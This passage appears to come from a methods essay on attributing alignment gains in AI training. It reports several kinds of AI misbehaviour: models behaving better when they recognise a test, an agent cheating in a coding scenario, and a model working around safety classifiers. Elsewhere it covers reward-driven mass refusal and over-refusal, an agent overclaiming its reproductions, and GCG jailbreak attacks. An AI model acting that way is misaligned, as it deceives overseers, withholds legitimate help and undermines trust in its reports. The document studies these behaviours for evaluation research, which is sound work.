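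Researchers have changed a model's awareness of being tested by suppressing particular features of its activations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an example from the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Anthropic suppressed features that had become more prominent during alignment training. When it suppressed one for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, which moved it back towards its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Some of Sonnet 4.5's apparent progress therefore probably depended on recognising the test. But a model that is less alert to suspicious content may misbehave more for other reasons too, and strong interventions can damage a model generally. Heidari and colleagues saw a model return empty responses after such an intervention. Suppressing unrelated features by the same amount would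 serve as a sham treatment to check for general damage.

It is simpler to tell the model about the test. A LessWrong author, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a coding-agent scenario that invites cheating, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. These are the cheating rates for two versions of Claude Fable:

| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Improvement |
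|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

This is a factorial design with model version and label as the factors. Half of the improvement in the labelled scenario disappears when the label is removed. The remaining 23 points may also include some test recognition, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test without the label. The result comes from one scenario and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but any team could add the same two columns to its own ablation table with little extra work.

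The wording of the label matters. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling OpenAI's agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for raised their success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if it was wrong. Peralice's line also named a purpose, so the two results are compatible.

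Hsu and Arnesen also found, unexpectedly, that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations with real users. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the evaluation's purpose. A team therefore can't assume that test scores always overstate safety. A component could appear to make a model less safe only because it causes the model to misinterpret the test.

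System cards from 2026 measure evaluation awareness more closely than before, but they don't estimate how much of the gain it explains. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from its automated audit, and in 43% of them it connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. Cheema objects that the card says almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Taken at face value, the 43% means only that awareness could have changed the misbehaviour rate by up to 43 percentage points in either direction. Anthropic had been more cautious with Claude Haiku 4.5, withholding full results on its blackmail and framing scenarios because the model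 so often recognised them (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Testing on real conversations avoids many of the clues in invented ones that a model is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI takes past conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the opening and has the candidate model write what comes next. OpenAI also tried this on about 100,000 public chats, an option for teams without private data. It tested five of its models for 19 categories of bad behaviour and compared the results with rates in actual use. The approach suits common harms such as sycophancy, but it can't do much for rare, high-stakes situations because few real conversations contain them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) concedes that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable in those situations, since a model could reasonably suspect a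 test when given a task that nobody would yet give it in actual use.

If a gain disappears outside the test, the team still won't know whether the model learned superficial features of the test or deliberately adapted to it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the two look identical within the test. Either could explain why Anthropic's training on test-like scenarios didn't improve results on its broader audits. The difference hardly matters for attribution, because in both cases the team shouldn't credit the component with improving alignment.

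### Measuring harms in every arm

The team should write its list of likely harms before training, when it doesn't yet know which ones would be embarrassing. A good start is the opposite of whatever the method is meant to fix:

| Aim | Opposite failure to measure |
|---|---|
| Fewer harmful answers | Refusing harmless requests |
| Less sycophancy | Discouraging users, or contradicting them when they are right |
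| Fewer factual errors | Vague answers, or none, to questions the model could answer |
| More accurate reasoning | More wrong answers given confidently, and less variety between attempts |

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to count both harm and over-refusal as failures. The second row is a real case from the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, where Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging or moralising.

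Each harm then needs a margin, the largest worsening that the team would accept. The test against this margin is one-sided, unlike an equivalence test, because nobody minds if over-refusal falls. For example, the GPQA score fell by one point after SafeChain training. If we again treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of that loss is about 5 points and its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 9 points, so the result can't rule out serious damage. If the true loss were zero, the team would need about 7,700 questions for an 80% chance of showing that it is under 2 points.

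Detecting rare harms takes even more responses. If a team sees no failures in $n$ responses, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so a clean run of 300 is consistent with a rate of 1%. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and caught it working around safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of 0.01%, a team would have to examine about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

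A claim that none of ten harms exceeded its margin needs no correction for multiple tests, because it requires every test to succeed. However, if the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless component, that component will pass all ten only 11% of the time. The team can collect more data or report which harms it has and hasn't ruled out.

The paper should report results for the whole list, including those that got worse. The Mythos 5.1 card is a fair example, reporting that the model is less likely to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has finished a task, but also that it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and responds badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Such a card can't show which part of training caused each change, because it compares finished models. To find that out, the team has to run the same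 list on every ablation arm. If removing a component preserves the gain and eliminates a side effect, the team should drop that component. Testing only the full pipeline would not reveal this.

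## Reproducing and reporting an attribution

All of a team's ablation arms usually share the same training code, data files and grading script, so an error in any of these can survive a thorough set of ablations. Outsiders have three ways to look for such errors:

| Check | Errors it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the evaluation on the released models | An unfair prompt or token limit, a misleading metric, a lucky evaluation run | It reveals little about training, so a lucky training seed or a badly trained baseline can go unnoticed |
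| Retrain the models from the released code | A lucky training seed, missing data, settings that differ from the paper's | The new run repeats any bug in the code |
| Test the claim with new code and other models | Bugs in the original code, gains that depend on one base model | If the gain disappears, the new code may be at fault |

Retraining from the original code would only have repeated the DeepSpeed bug, for example, which a second codebase exposed.

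What researchers release determines which checks others can run. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to look for the code, data and model weights behind a sample of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Of the 687 papers the classifier could fully verify, 33% had released all three, 44% no weights, and 13% no code. Outsiders could therefore rerun the evaluations in only a third of the papers without training a model themselves.

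Even a rerun can go wrong if the paper and the code disagree. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested a released world model, which plans by predicting how its surroundings will change. The same weights reached the goal in 84% of attempts with the settings in the released code, but in 14% with the settings described in the paper. An outsider who followed the paper would have blamed the model for failures caused by the settings.

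### Five methods for making models more factual

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) applied these checks to five alignment methods meant to reduce false statements. None of the five reproduced in full.

One of them, KnowRL, shows why a rerun should check more than the headline number. Its paper reports that accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues measured a similar rise with the released model, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But this metric counts only the questions the model answers, and the gain came from the model declining more of them. The share it declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0% after training, while the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two out of 500.

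Retraining KnowRL revealed a mismatch between its code and its paper. The released configuration has a learning rate ten times higher than the paper's, and every run at that rate ended with the model refusing nearly all questions. The reward helps to explain this. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, an attempt earns on average

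$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1,$$

so refusing pays better whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. With the paper's learning rate and its preliminary SFT stage, however, refusals stayed near 0.2% during training.

For another method, FactAlign, the rerun and the retraining gave different results. The released model scored 2.7 points above its starting model on a measure that combines accuracy with the number of supported facts. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the general-purpose data that FactAlign's developers had mixed in, the score fell by 2.6 points. The original paper also reported a small drop without those data. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the data mixture and not on the new objective alone. Measuring how much the objective adds would require training another arm with the mixture and an ordinary loss.

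They then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on the same tests. No method significantly improved accuracy on short questions. On long answers, the only significant gains were an increase of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 for FactGRPO and a precision gain for FAITH, which had learned to answer in about three words. These results are weak evidence against the methods, because each had one training run and some had far less training than in the original papers. They are better evidence about the tests, because filtering out true but irrelevant statements lowered precision by 4 to 15 points, while no method that still wrote long answers raised it by even 2.

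The reproduction also makes a doubtful attribution. FactGRPO's reward counts true statements even when they are off topic. Such statements appear in 36% of its biographies, which Amatya and colleagues cite as a sign that the model was exploiting the reward. But the rates for the methods that write long answers ranged from 36% to 46%, so FactGRPO was at the low end, and the comparison doesn't show that its reward caused the off-topic statements.

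### "A Sober Look"

The most thorough rerun of published models concerns mathematics. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, first measured how far scores moved when they changed only the evaluation:

| What changed | Largest effect reported |
|---|---|
| Random seed, over 20 evaluations | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
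| Top-p, which restricts sampling to the likeliest words | 8 points |
| Computer cluster, over five clusters | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points for one model, none for the other |

Leaving out the chat template, the formatting placed around each message when a chat model is trained, lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models. A tight limit on response length also lowered scores by cutting off answers.

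These are the largest effects, and chance inflates some of them. Five averages, each over ten AIME evaluations, would typically span about 4 points even on identical hardware, so the choice of cluster probably accounts for only part of the 8-point spread. The 4.5-point software difference is based on three seeds and is less than twice its standard error.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then scored published models under one protocol. Each model got its best sampling settings and the right template, and they averaged ten evaluations on AIME and three on MATH-500. Here are some of the results, in percent:

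| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but these disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that DeepScaleR was the only reinforcement-learning method applied to R1-Distill 1.5B that brought robust gains across the tests. Reinforcement learning on base models produced real gains, but most were no larger than those from Qwen's own instruction tuning, and the gains on AIME largely disappeared on the 2025 questions. SFT on reasoning written by stronger models held up better. OpenThinker,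 for example, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025.

Some of the negative conclusions are too firm. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, but its lead there is 4.7 points, or about 2.3 standard errors when calculated from the published spreads. But those standard errors cover only random variation in the evaluation, because the study had one trained model per method.

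Later work has confirmed that evaluation scores are noisy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a single trained model scored from 20.4% to 23.3% on AIME 2025 over six evaluations. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no consistent loss of variety after training when they allowed up to ten attempts per problem, but *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites studies in which the base model overtakes the trained one when both get many more attempts, in one case up to 1,024. Both results can be right because they concern different numbers of attempts.

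### Noise in safety evaluations

In jailbreak tests, the attack is another part of the pipeline that can vary. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) trace noise through the choice of prompts, the attack and the judging.

Common sets of harmful prompts have only 100 to 500 items, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Researchers often choose their own subset without documenting how they chose it, so others have to rerun every baseline on that subset to make a fair comparison.

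Beyer and colleagues measured how small choices in an attack affect its success rate. They ran GCG, which searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% among reasonable configurations with a system message, and was 47% without one. Against an older Llama model, mishandling an invisible whitespace token cut the success rate by 28%. A team that tested its new defence with one configuration and the baseline with another could easily credit the defence with a difference caused by the configurations.

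Beyer and colleagues nearly make this mistake themselves. They report that storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced the success rate by 14 points, but the two configurations they compare, at 85% and 71%, also use different chat templates. With the same template, the drop is 6 points, from 77% to 71%.

The number of attempts matters because the judge can make a mistake on each one. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of responses as harmful. If the mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries up to 100 times per prompt and stops at the first apparent success would seem to succeed on 63% of prompts. The gap between two judges' verdicts can also depend on the model being graded. Beyer and colleagues had two popular judges grade about 5.3 million responses and found that this gap varied by up to 24 points across four models, even though all four derive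 from Mistral 7B. They recommend that anyone proposing an attack or defence check around 100 verdicts by hand and report refusals of harmless requests alongside safety.

The paper also presents arguments for accepting small test sets and imperfect judges. Strong attacks can need hundreds of thousands of model computations per prompt, so requiring larger test sets would exclude many academic groups. Fifty prompts can reveal a large effect. Language is too ambiguous for any judge to ever be fully objective, and other fields have advanced quickly with flawed metrics.

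The point about large effects is sound for a claim such as "this attack breaks the model". It doesn't help attribute a gain to one of two similar defences, because 50 prompts leave an uncertainty of about 14 points either way. A field may make progress despite noisy metrics, but any particular paper's explanation can still be wrong.

### What to publish

Outsiders can check an attribution much more easily if the paper or its supplement includes the following:

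| Item | Wrong attribution it would expose |
|---|---|
| Every component that changed, with the code and settings used | Crediting a new loss with a gain from new data |
| All ablation arms, including failures | Crediting one component with a gain that needs two, or hiding how many variants the winner beat |
| Number of runs and search ranges for each arm | Crediting the method with the benefit of better tuning |
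| Average response length for each arm, with raw and length-controlled scores | Mistaking longer answers for better ones |
| The judge's exact version and prompt | Mistaking the judge's taste, or its relation to the training data, for quality |
| Human labels for a random sample from each arm | Crediting a method that has only made errors harder for the judge to spot |
| Scores for every training and evaluation seed | Crediting the method with a lucky run |
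| Side effects in every arm, including refusals | Counting a trade as an improvement, as with KnowRL's refusals |

Individual responses and verdicts are worth adding where possible, because outsiders can then apply a new judge or length adjustment without running the models.

Conferences already ask for some of this. Under the NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026), researchers should provide scripts for both their new method and their baselines, and state which experiments the scripts omit. That item concerns experiments in the paper, so a team would still have to choose to disclose any experimental arms it left out of the paper. Beyer and colleagues want such rules to be mandatory and specific to each subfield, because researchers tend to ignore general advice that doesn't fit their work.

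### When nobody can repeat the run

Few teams can train their largest model twice. They can still evaluate it many times, repeat the key ablations on smaller models, and state the sizes at which they tested each component. Testing at two or more small sizes is much better than testing at one, because the ranking of methods can reverse as models grow. If a component's effect shrinks steadily with size, the team shouldn't assume that any of it remains in the largest model.

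Outside researchers have smaller compute budgets, which limits what a failed reproduction can show. FactGRPO's developers trained all of a model's weights on 40 GPUs for about 3,700 steps. In their reproduction, Amatya and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for 400 steps. Precision on biographies rose by only 1.1 points, compared with 21 in the original paper. They rightly treat this as a result for a tenth of the training, not for the full method.

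Missing materials can make a reproduction's results hard to explain. The developers of FLAME, another of the five methods, released neither their code nor their reward models, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes. FLAME still made biographies more accurate than standard training did, but it won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons against the standard pipeline, down from the 51.2% its paper reported. The substitutes, the newer judge or chance could each explain the drop, and nobody can tell which did without the original code and reward models. Amatya and colleagues wrote to the developers of all five methods about such discrepancies, but only one group had replied by publication.

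Commercial laboratories have stronger reasons to withhold data and weights. An outside evaluator with inside access could still check a good deal:

- whether the list of changed components is complete
- whether the laboratory ran ablation arms that it didn't report
- how models saved after each training stage score on the same tests
- whether test questions, or scenarios much like them, appear in the training data
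- whether people who don't know which arm wrote a response agree with the judge

Most of this work requires reading records and running evaluations, not new training. If the training run that would settle the attribution doesn't exist, the evaluator needs the laboratory's compute to do it. The public benefits only if the evaluator can publish unfavourable results.

### AI systems that plan and run ablations

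AI agents could reduce the labour of this checking, though not the compute. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether models can plan ablations. In one task, the model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations, which a panel of LLM judges compares with those in the full paper. In the other, it reads a full conference submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the judges compare with the ones reviewers requested.

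In the benchmark's 2026 version, the best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the target ablations on average. On a small set of papers, PhD students had an F1 score of 0.66 and GPT-5.4 had 0.43. F1 penalises both missed ablations and wrong guesses. Newer models may do better. Models were better at suggesting the removal of a component than at finding a sensible replacement for it, and often proposed changing a numerical setting instead. This is a serious weakness for attribution, because sham components are replacements.

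Little of the low score comes from the benchmark rejecting good ablations that the original researchers never ran. When Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals, 58 matched the paper and only 7 of the others were valuable. A more basic problem is that the benchmark treats whatever the researchers did as the correct answer, so a model that copies their plan gets full marks even if they removed components one at a time and missed an interaction.

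*DAGLoop*, the automated system that keeps a component's prerequisites in both arms, also runs the experiments. Wang and colleagues compared versions of it on six programming tasks, with scores from 0 to 1:

| How the system tests its ideas | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Each component with its prerequisites in place | 0.537 |
| Each component separately, without them | 0.500 |
| Only the complete program | 0.491 |

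Testing components without their prerequisites was hardly better than not testing them at all. The full system came first on all six tasks, but each score averages only two runs. The tasks mostly involve making programs faster, which is far easier to measure than aligned behaviour.

Agents are less reliable at reproducing other people's results. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers each, with a specific result to reproduce. The highest success rate was 41% on papers with code, data and weights, 27% on those without weights, and 15% on those without code. One agent led in the first two groups and another in the third. The most common mistake was writing the method from scratch without checking any part against the paper's numbers. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the strongest agents would probably do better.

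In a much larger effort in 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from ICML, another machine-learning conference. According to a summary of Abid's report, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. They counted 266 papers as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single agent's verdict is weak evidence for or against a claim.

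An agent's own report is weaker evidence still. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, one agent claimed 43 successful reproductions, but the auditing model confirmed only 10 of its runs. Failures are also hard to interpret. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method but did not match the published number. Nobody had reproduced those papers by hand, so the cause could be the agent, the paper or an unlucky seed.
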